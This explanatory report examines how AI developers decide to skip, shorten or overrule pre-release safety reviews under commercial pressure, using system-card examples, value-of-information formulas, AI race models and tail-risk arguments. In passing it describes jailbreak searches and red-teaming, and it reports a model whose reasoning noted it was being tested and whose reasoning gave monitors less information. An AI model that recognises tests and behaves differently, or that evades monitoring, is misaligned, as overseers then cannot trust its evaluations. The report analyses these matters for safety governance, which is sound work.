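# How AI developers decide which safety reviews to waive under release pressure

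## What pre-release safety reviews are and how they get waived

A pre-release safety review is any check an AI developer runs before launch to judge whether a model is safe enough, together with the decision the developer bases on it. Some checks measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Others look for unsafe behaviour by the model itself, or test whether its safeguards withstand attacks.

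Developers write most of the rules for these reviews themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compared the twelve frameworks published at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and nine cover when or how often it must run its tests.

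A waiver is a decision to release without a safety review that policy or normal practice calls for, or despite the review's adverse result. The decision can be written or tacit. A team that runs out of time and releases before finishing its tests has in effect granted a waiver. This report covers waivers motivated by release pressure, meaning the lost revenue, weaker market position or missed deadlines that decision-makers expect if they delay a launch.

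### From late training to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example for following the process. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two capability levels in its framework, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and specific. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and their results.) OpenAI describes some internal steps only briefly, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covers those in more detail. The stages overlap in practice, so the order below is partly for convenience.

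Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training and which Anthropic calls snapshots. Some were "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety training, included because refusals can hide what a model can do. Different checkpoints did best in different fields, and Anthropic counted the highest score any of them reached. Also at this stage, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

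An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and automated evaluations run with little human help. For biological risk, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Astra scored 55.8%, while a group of 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded the warning mark on three of four such evaluations, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for High biological capability. One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% mark, but it had declined to answer many of them. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI took the cautious option of using the higher score.

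Experts then look for what fixed tests miss, through work known as red-teaming. People, or programs acting for them, deliberately try to get harmful results out of a system to learn whether it can produce them. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised but gave no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A similar attack on an operating system took less than 12 hours. These figures are machine time, reported without a count of staff hours. The most recent head count available is from 2024, when OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers on GPT-4o, in four phases from early March to late June.

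Safeguard tests check whether users can get at a model's dangerous ability, if it has one. The main threat is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals and the filters around it. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or a little over eight days on a thousand of them. That figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

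Outside organisations also test the model itself, often in very little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found little misbehaviour, but the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did not complete its planned tests of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges but did not observe it succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did record successes against hardened software. With only Irregular's result, the company would have had a weaker basis for the Critical classification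 and the stronger safeguards that came with it.

Staff then write up the findings for the people who make the decision. For Opus 4.6, three of Anthropic's teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and both documents went to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's framework. At OpenAI, an advisory group made a recommendation informed by an internal report on safeguards, and the company's leadership made the decision. Some reviews also call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card, by contrast, can list results without arguing for a conclusion. Anthropic's framework at the time called for something close to a safety case, an "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned goals, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher.

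A developer can approve a release with limits. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

The available figures cover only hours for a few tests, chip time for part of another, three days for one outside tester, and a head count from a much older model, so they don't show how much time or staff a whole review takes. Any estimate of how many days a developer saves by dropping a given check is mostly a guess.

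### Six forms of waiver

Suppose a developer has told customers to expect a new model on Friday, but the safety review is behind schedule. The developer can give up part of the review in six ways.

- Omitting a check means that nobody runs it. Example: the only biologist on the team is away, so the model ships without the biological-weapons evaluation that the framework lists.
- Shortening a check means running it with less time, or with fewer tasks, attempts or people. Example: outside testers who were expecting two weeks with the model get a weekend.
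- Reusing results means letting an earlier model or checkpoint stand in for the one about to ship. Example: managers file the scores from a March checkpoint as the scores of the model that finished training in May.
- Classifying the release as too minor means that the review never becomes compulsory. Example: the product team labels the model an "update", because the framework demands full testing only for new models.
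- Postponing a check means launching first and testing afterwards. Example: the model goes live on Friday and the red team starts work on Monday.
- Overruling a result means that the check runs, the model fails it, and the launch goes ahead. Example: the red team reports that the safeguards do not hold, and the chief executive approves the release anyway.

Shortening is probably the hardest of these to spot, because a shortened test still yields a number that looks like any other. It also biases the result toward understating what a model can do. Evaluations set a lower bound on capability, as OpenAI acknowledges, and more time or better tools may reveal more. In the browser test, if the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded that Astra could not produce a working attack. After a day and a half, they would have recorded an attack only on the version with some of its protections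 missing.

Reuse can be sound when two models are nearly the same, but somebody has to show that they are. Checkpoints of a single model were found to differ in their strengths from field to field, which is a reason for doubt.

Pressure can also weaken a review without anyone deciding to weaken it, and the review would still look complete on a checklist. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company did not think this posed a significant risk, since it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

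It is also not always clear whether a developer has overruled a result. Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than its predecessor's had, and OpenAI called the decrease substantial. OpenAI launched Astra anyway because, it said, other tests showed the model was more likely to respect safety restrictions. Whether OpenAI overruled an adverse result or weighed one result against another depends on whether it had set a pass mark for monitoring beforehand. Without one, a developer can treat almost any bad result as one consideration among several. OpenAI writes that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it does not give a number for the limit in that passage.

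Anthropic had a related difficulty with Opus 4.6. Low enough scores would have let the company easily rule out that the model had reached the next threshold for automated research, but Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the cutoff. Anthropic then ruled it out mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The company was open about this, but once a numerical test is inconclusive, the decision depends on the judgment of people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

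### Exemptions and breaches

Most of the acts on that list can also be legitimate. A developer is using an exemption if it skips a check under a rule written beforehand and the model meets the rule's condition. Skipping a check that the rule requires is a breach. Many cases fall between the two, because the developer departs from its normal practice and no written rule applies.

GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model that OpenAI added to the Astra family later in September 2026, is probably an example of an exemption. OpenAI writes that separate tests for Critical biological capability were "not required" for Luna, because it had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test at the High level. This is sensible, since a model that does worse on the easier tests is unlikely to do better on the harder ones. But OpenAI does not cite a rule there. A rule set before the results are known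 binds the developer even when they are inconvenient, and without one the developer can find a reason afterwards to fit any result.

A developer can compare a new model with an earlier one and still test the new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, but it also reports evaluations of Opus 5 itself. The comparison supports those new results, and would count as reuse of the earlier assessment only if it replaced them.

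To classify a particular case, an outsider needs the rule as written on the day of the decision, which is often public, and the facts the developer had that day, which seldom are.

### What outsiders can know

System cards are the main public source, and developers write them about their own products. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a fuller internal report and omits details that attackers could use. That is a good reason to omit them, but readers cannot check the document the leadership relied on. OpenAI also revised the card on three dates in September, after launch, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured evaluation, so the current online version differs slightly from the one that accompanied the release. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its models' evaluations and safeguards, which are easier to read than system cards but further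 removed from the evidence.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a result describes. Anthropic states that its results for Opus 4.6 refer to the released version unless it specifies otherwise, and adds that many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Using the highest score is the cautious way to measure danger, but it means that some scores may not describe the released version.

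When a model card reports no result for a test, the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, may have judged it irrelevant, or may plan to run it later. Only some of these are waivers, and readers can't tell from the card which one occurred.

A published log of waivers would settle many such cases, as would a numerical rule for granting them, such as one that lets a team skip a check when the estimated risk falls below a stated figure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes neither among the nine elements it identifies across the twelve frameworks, although all twelve address accountability in some way. A single developer could still publish a log, but Anthropic and OpenAI mention neither a log nor a numerical rule where they describe how they decided to release Opus 4.6 and Astra.

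That leaves indirect evidence, which comes from comparing a framework's promises with the cards and their dates, from staff and outside testers, and from investigations after failures. Each source is biased in its own way. Developers choose what goes into a card, and people who speak out are more likely to be unhappy with a decision than content with it. Investigations mostly follow failures, so a waiver that did no visible harm may never come to light.

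## The expected-cost argument for skipping a check

A manager may have a reasonable argument for skipping a safety check. Checks take time and money, many find nothing serious, and a developer that ran every conceivable test would never release a model. Whether a check is worth running depends on the time and money it takes and on how much its result is likely to improve the developer's decision. Decision analysts call that improvement the value of information.

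In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed how to calculate what information is worth. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid. Its best bid has an expected profit of 27 units. Howard then asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either unknown. Knowing its own costs would raise the expected profit to 28 units, so that knowledge is worth 1 unit. Knowing the lowest competing bid would raise it to 54, so that knowledge is worth 27. The range of possible competing bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but the company could do far more with knowledge of the bids, because it could bid just under its competitors whenever the contract was worth having.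 A real study can't be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, because it is less reliable.

### The rule and an example

Suppose a developer will release a model unless a check gives it a reason to stop. Howard's method then says to run the check if

p·d·(L − F) > c + D·t + (1 − p)·f·A

where

- p is the chance that the model has a serious defect, and d is the chance that the check finds it;
- L is the loss if the developer ships the defect, and F is the cost of fixing it first;
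- c is the cost of the check, D is the cost of a day's delay, and t is the number of days;
- f is the false-alarm rate (how often the check flags a sound model), and A is the cost of a false alarm.

The left side is the average saving from the check. With probability p·d, there is a defect and the check finds it, so the developer pays F instead of L. The right side is the sum of the price of the check, the cost of the delay, and the average cost of investigating defects that don't exist.

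In an invented example, a release has a 1% chance of a serious defect, and the check finds 60% of such defects. Shipping one would cost $500 million, and fixing it first would cost $20 million. The check is then worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $480 million, or $2.88 million. If it delays the launch by 14 days at $1 million a day, it costs $14 million, not counting staff and false alarms, so under the rule the developer would skip it. Even a perfect check, Howard's clairvoyant, would be worth only $4.8 million, so improving the test would not change the decision.

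The table gives the value at which the check would just pay for itself, changing one number at a time.

| Quantity | In the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the defect ships (L) | $500 million | about $2.35 billion |
| Chance of a serious defect (p) | 1% | about 4.9% |
| Cost of a day's delay (D) | $1 million | about $206,000 |
| Length of the delay (t) | 14 days | about 2.9 days |

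The finance department can probably estimate D fairly well, and the test team knows roughly what t is. The chance p of a defect that nobody has seen before and the loss it would cause are much closer to guesses. Two honest people could put p at 1% and 5% and reach opposite answers about whether to skip the check. The formula is therefore less precise than it looks, because its answer depends mostly on the inputs the developer knows least about.

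The formula also explains why a developer might shorten a check rather than drop it. Suppose a one-day version would find 30% of serious defects. It is worth $1.44 million and costs $1 million in delay, so under the rule the developer should run it. This is a good decision as long as nobody later mistakes the result for that of the full test.

### A launch date that cannot move

If the executives have promised a date and will keep it whatever the tests show, every remaining check is worth nothing by this rule. The developer will ship the defect even if it knows about it, so a check never lets it pay F instead of L, and the left side of the formula is zero. Washburn, in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper on the value of information in warfare, makes the general point that information is worthless to a decision-maker who has no power to use it. He adds that people seek, and even pay for, information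 they cannot use to affect the outcome.

This applies even to a check that is nearly free. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and runs overnight alongside other launch work, delaying nothing. If the release date can move, the test is worth $2.88 million in the example above, and skipping it would be foolish. If the date can't move, the developer saves $100,000 by cancelling the test. An executive who fixes the date has therefore in effect waived the remaining checks, even if staff still run them and file the reports. The rule takes the fixed date as given, so it can't show whether promising that date was a mistake. To find that out, one has to apply the rule at the point when executives could still have kept the date open.

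Few launches are this rigid. A developer can keep its date and still restrict the model to vetted users, switch off a risky tool or add a filter. OpenAI, for example, limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A check is then worth the part of L that such measures would avoid, which may be most of it or very little, depending on the defect.

### How rivals raise the cost of a day

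If a rival might launch first, a day's delay costs more than a day's sales. Suppose that being first is worth $2 billion to the developer and that each day of delay raises the chance of being beaten by 0.2 percentage points. That adds $4 million to the expected cost of each day's delay. This raises D from $1 million to $5 million, the cost of the two-week check to $70 million, and the break-even loss to about $11.7 billion. The rival can make the same calculation, and if it drops its own checks in response, the first developer is more likely to be beaten and has more reason to skip another check.

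*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models where a process like this ends. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

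The model's Nash equilibrium is the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now riskier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(e·n), capped at 1, which is full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams n or the enmity e increases. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

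The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who learns that the runner-up is close behind. Applied loosely to AI companies, this suggests that a rumour about a competitor's launch date could lead a developer to waive a check it would otherwise have run.

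The model assumes one race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and more safety always means less speed. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and it leaves out lawsuits, regulation and customers who stop buying. It fits ordinary product releases poorly, since a company that ships second still has customers. These simplifications make the model better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for its size.

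Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but risk a setback that affects only them, and the risk grows the more often they do it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which outsiders may discover the neglect, and the developer then loses its sales. Both changes give the developer a private reason to be careful, which makes L larger in the check-or-skip formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally whoever caused it, it cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second, so the fear of being beaten determines their choice.

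*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the same problem. It models three labs taking AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption from another group's scenario, not a finding. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership, but chose the strength of that contest to make the labs race as fast as the scenario assumes, so its estimated effect includes everything the other factors can't explain. The result on restraint is more useful here. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety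 than it would from a rule that binds everyone. In this model, a manager who objects that rivals won't wait is therefore partly right.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. In an unplanned search for other patterns, the researchers found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. The effect of falling behind, named in the title, was weaker and statistically significant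 in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The games were small and the search was unplanned, but the results suggest that people in a race may respond more to the rival than to p and L.

### Letting junior staff approve low-risk releases

A large developer changes its products too often for senior people to review every change. It can instead set a delegated approval threshold, a level of estimated risk below which a junior manager, a product team or an automated tool may approve a release without them. In theory, the developer finds this threshold by solving the same formula for p, the chance of a serious defect. Suppose a senior review takes three days and otherwise has the same costs and benefits as the check in the example. The review pays for itself when p is above $3 million divided by $288 million, or about 1%. Below that, the developer should let the junior manager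 decide.

Skipping a check can save a lot of money. Suppose a developer makes 50 small releases a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious defect. Senior reviews of all 50 would cost $150 million in delay and prevent about $14 million in expected losses, so reviewing every release would not make financial sense.

Much depends on who estimates the risk. The people who know most about a release are usually those who built it, and they are also waiting to launch it. Even without lying, a team that believes in its product will tend to think of reasons why the risk is 0.5% and not 2%. If the threshold is 1%, that difference decides whether anyone senior looks at the release. The process is also somewhat circular, because the team has to estimate the risk before anyone will do the review, and the review is partly a way of finding out what the risk is.

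Developers learn only slowly from experience whether they have estimated the risk of skipping a check correctly. If each release carried a 1% risk of serious failure, a developer would still have a 61% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. A clean record over 50 releases is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, favouring it by about 1.6 to 1, though it will probably feel much stronger to the people who achieved it.

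A team can also get under the line by splitting a launch. Suppose a new assistant comes with web access, long-term memory and permission to make purchases, and the whole package carries a 2% risk, which is above the line. If the team releases the model and then the three features separately, at 0.5% each, all four releases are below the line, but the total risk is still 2%. It may be higher, because memory and purchasing could each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and a reviewer who sees only the latest change has no reason to consider the combination. Teams often split launches for good engineering reasons, such as being able to undo a small change quickly, so a split launch doesn't prove that the team meant to avoid review. A developer can address the problem by measuring each release against the last version that had a full review, instead of against the previous release.

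Even without splitting, small risks add up. Fifty independent releases at 0.1% each give a total risk of 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. This does not by itself show that the delegation was wrong. Expected costs add, so if skipping the senior review was right for each release, it was right for all 50. But fifty people each approved a 0.1% risk, and nobody asked the chief executive, who would have refused 4.9%, about the total. Considering the releases together also reveals another option. The 14-day check from the first example is worth only $288,000 for a release with a 0.1% risk. If the developer could examine the year's 50 changes together in one such check, it would be worth about $14.4 million, slightly more than its cost of $14 million.

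The 4.9% figure is correct only if the releases fail independently. If they all rely on the same filter, they may all fail for the same reason, and the chance of at least one failure is lower than 4.9%. But if the team has misjudged the filter, its estimates for all 50 releases are wrong.

### Why waived checks are riskier than they look

Releases that skip review will tend to be riskier than estimated, even if nobody deliberately biases the estimates and errors are as often too high as too low. This is because anyone who uses imperfect estimates to pick the best-looking of several options tends to pick one whose estimate was too favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this statistical effect. In an example from the paper, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are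 right on average with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

A risk threshold similarly selects for underestimates. If 100 releases each carry a true risk of 2%, and assessors rate half of them at 0.5% and half at 3.5%, the average estimate is exactly right. But with a threshold of 1%, the 50 releases rated at 0.5% go out without a senior review. The developer should expect one serious defect among them, four times the number its estimates imply. The overestimated releases don't cause this problem because they go to a senior reviewer, who can correct the estimate.

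Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in another paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, studied auctions for drilling rights, where the oil company that most overestimates a tract's value tends to win it and overpay. If six companies make unbiased estimates spread evenly between zero and twice the true value, and each bids its estimate, the winner pays 71% too much on average. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. A manager who asks six colleagues how risky a launch is and accepts the most reassuring answer will tend to underestimate the risk for the same reason. If the colleagues' estimates are spread in the same way, the lowest will average 29% of the true risk.

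How much this matters depends on how different the releases are. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting simulation figures in their paper, confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. A new font is safer than a new flagship model, and no plausible error will reverse that ranking. The problem is worst among releases of similar risk, where the ranking is mostly noise.

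Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average for similar cases, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. If similar releases average a 2% risk and the assessors' errors vary about as much as the true risks do, an estimate of 0.5% should move halfway to the average, to 1.25%. That is above the line, so the release gets its senior review. The developer needs to know how noisy its estimates are, which it could learn by running the full check on a random sample of the releases that fell below the line.

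### When waiving is the right decision

Redundancy is probably the best reason to skip a check. In the base example, a model that has passed one check with a 60% detection rate has a remaining defect risk of about 0.4%. A second check with the same detection rate that misses different defects is then worth $1.16 million, compared with $2.88 million if the first check had not been run. A second check that would find only the defects the first one finds is worth nothing.

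But a developer should be careful about judging checks one at a time. Howard found that knowing two things together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a model does $500 million of harm only if it has a dangerous ability and its safeguards are weak, each with an independent 10% chance, and that the fix costs $60 million. If a perfect test finds the ability, the expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the developer ships without the fix, just as it would have without the test. The same is true of a test of the safeguards alone, so a manager who considers the two tests separately will waive both. But running both tests saves the developer $440 million in the 1% of cases where both results are bad, so the pair is worth $4.4 million.

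A shortage of reviewers is another good reason to skip a check. If only five people can do serious biological red-teaming, a week they spend on a minor update takes a week away from a new flagship model. The developer should assign them to whichever review would prevent more expected harm. If that is the flagship review, waiving the check on the update is justified. The shortage becomes a weaker excuse over several years, because the developer decides how many reviewers to hire.

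Delay can also hurt the public by keeping people on the old model when the new one is safer. Suppose the old model does $300,000 of harm a day and the new one would do $100,000. A fourteen-day delay then causes $2.8 million in additional harm, almost exactly what the check in the base example is worth. If the new model also helps doctors or finds security flaws, the delay postpones those benefits too. All these benefits belong in D only if someone has estimated them as carefully as the risks, because a launch team has an incentive to overestimate them.

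Howard would have objected to using the formula this way without the consent of the people at risk. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, he argued that when methods of this kind concern risks to life, only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may ethically use them. He thought courts should be able to forbid anyone from imposing more than a small risk of death on others, unless the person imposing it could show insurance to cover the damages. A favourable result from the formula does not amount to consent, and a developer that waives a check is often weighing its own revenue against losses that would fall on people who never agreed to the trade.

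## How severe tail risks limit the expected-cost argument

In the base example, a 14-day check was worth $2.88 million and cost $14 million in delay, so the developer had good reason to skip it. But that example left out disasters. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a defect that would help someone cause $1 trillion in harm, perhaps by starting an epidemic. This is a tail risk, a very unlikely outcome whose loss is so large that it can dominate the expected cost. If the check has a 60% chance of finding this defect too, it is worth another $60 million (0.0001 × 0.6 × $1 trillion), and the developer should run it.

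If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the tail risk adds only $6 million to the value of the check. The total is then $8.88 million, and the developer should skip the check after all. The decision changes at a probability of about 1 in 54,000, and nobody knows how to measure a probability that small for a new AI model.

### Why clean test results don't settle the question

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. Ruling out rates above the break-even point in the example would take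 about 160,000.

It is also unclear what would count as a trial. The developer wants to know whether releasing the model will lead to a disaster, so the natural trial is a release followed by years of use, and nobody will ever have 30,000 of those. A developer can run 30,000 prompts in an afternoon, but the prompts aren't independent, since a filter that misses one phrasing will probably miss similar ones. Attackers also look for prompts the testers missed instead of choosing them at random.

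A developer can also break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests asking separate assessors about five stages of a biological attack, from the idea for a weapon to its release. This is probably more reliable than one guess at the whole, and it stops a single optimist from deciding the result. But errors in the estimates multiply. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each stage, the chance of getting through all five is 1 in 100,000. At 16% per stage, it is about 1 in 10,000. Few assessors could justify choosing 10% over 16%, yet that difference decides whether the developer runs the check.

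### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer might reply that it estimates the chance of disaster at one in a million based on the argument in its safety case, not on a count of failures. At that probability, the tail risk adds only $600,000 to the value of the check.

The trouble is that the figure assumes the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

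P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

If there is a 1% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster given such a flaw, the last term is 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's estimate, and it again makes the check worth an extra $60 million. Nearly all the risk now comes from the possible flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly help. In the paper's example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000, the probability rises to just over one in a million.

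It would be surprising if the chance of a serious flaw in a safety case were below 1% in a field as young as AI. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. Most rounding errors don't matter, and none of these figures comes from AI, but OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation.

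The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Putting it at 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the total risk to about 1 in 90,000, and skipping the check is again the better choice. The formula still depends on guesswork, but it limits how much a very small number should reassure anyone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses the dangers of scientific experiments, cites a talk at Oxford that mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. Nobody can construct an argument reliable enough to support a figure like that, even if every step looks right.

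When an unreliable argument puts a risk close to zero, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an unreliable argument could just as easily overstate the risk as understate it.

A second safety case can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent safety cases each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If disaster follows 1% of the time when both are flawed, the chance of a disaster arising this way is one in a million. This is a good reason to bring in outside testers who use their own methods. Two teams that rely on the same evaluation software provide less protection than this calculation implies, because one bug could mislead them both.

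### When the largest losses dominate

So far the example has included only one possible disaster. In practice losses could be of any size, and the expected cost depends on how fast their probability falls as they get larger. The table below starts with a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. It shows how much each size of loss adds to the expected cost, depending on how much less likely a loss becomes when it is ten times as large.

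| Size of loss | 100 times rarer | 20 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $10,000 | $1.25 million | $80 million |

If losses become 100 times rarer at each step, the developer can ignore the largest ones. If they become 20 times rarer, losses above $1 billion make up about half the total. If they become only 5 times rarer, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends on where one stops counting. The first row is the same in all three cases, and it is the only one a developer is likely to have any experience with.

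The best-known work on this problem is Weitzman's (2009) *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which derives what he called the dismal theorem. He assumes that people must use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, its true width might be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with a fat tail, on which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman combines this with a standard assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more when people are already poor. As disasters get worse, the harm from losing a little more then grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value of that harm has no upper limit. This remains true with any finite amount of data.

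Weitzman knew that readers would distrust an infinite answer, so he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. This makes the answer finite but highly sensitive to the minimum, and nobody knows what the minimum should be. He saw the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations in which the possible losses have no known limit.

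William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, thought the theorem was correct but its assumptions rarely held. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a discussion draft (Nordhaus 2010), distinguishes weak tail dominance, in which rare events add a great deal to the expected cost but the total stays finite, from strong tail dominance, in which the total grows without limit. The last two columns of the table are rough examples. A fat tail produces strong dominance only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus checked this against falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was too thin for strong dominance unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. He found "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance" in climate change.

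Nordhaus also noted that the theorem doesn't take policies into account. Asteroids could cause unlimited harm, but if nobody can deflect the worst ones, those shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on deflection. Similarly, if a safety check has no chance of finding the trillion-dollar defect, the size of that loss doesn't make the check more valuable. Anyone who defends a check by citing tail risk therefore has to explain how it would find the problem and what the developer would then do.

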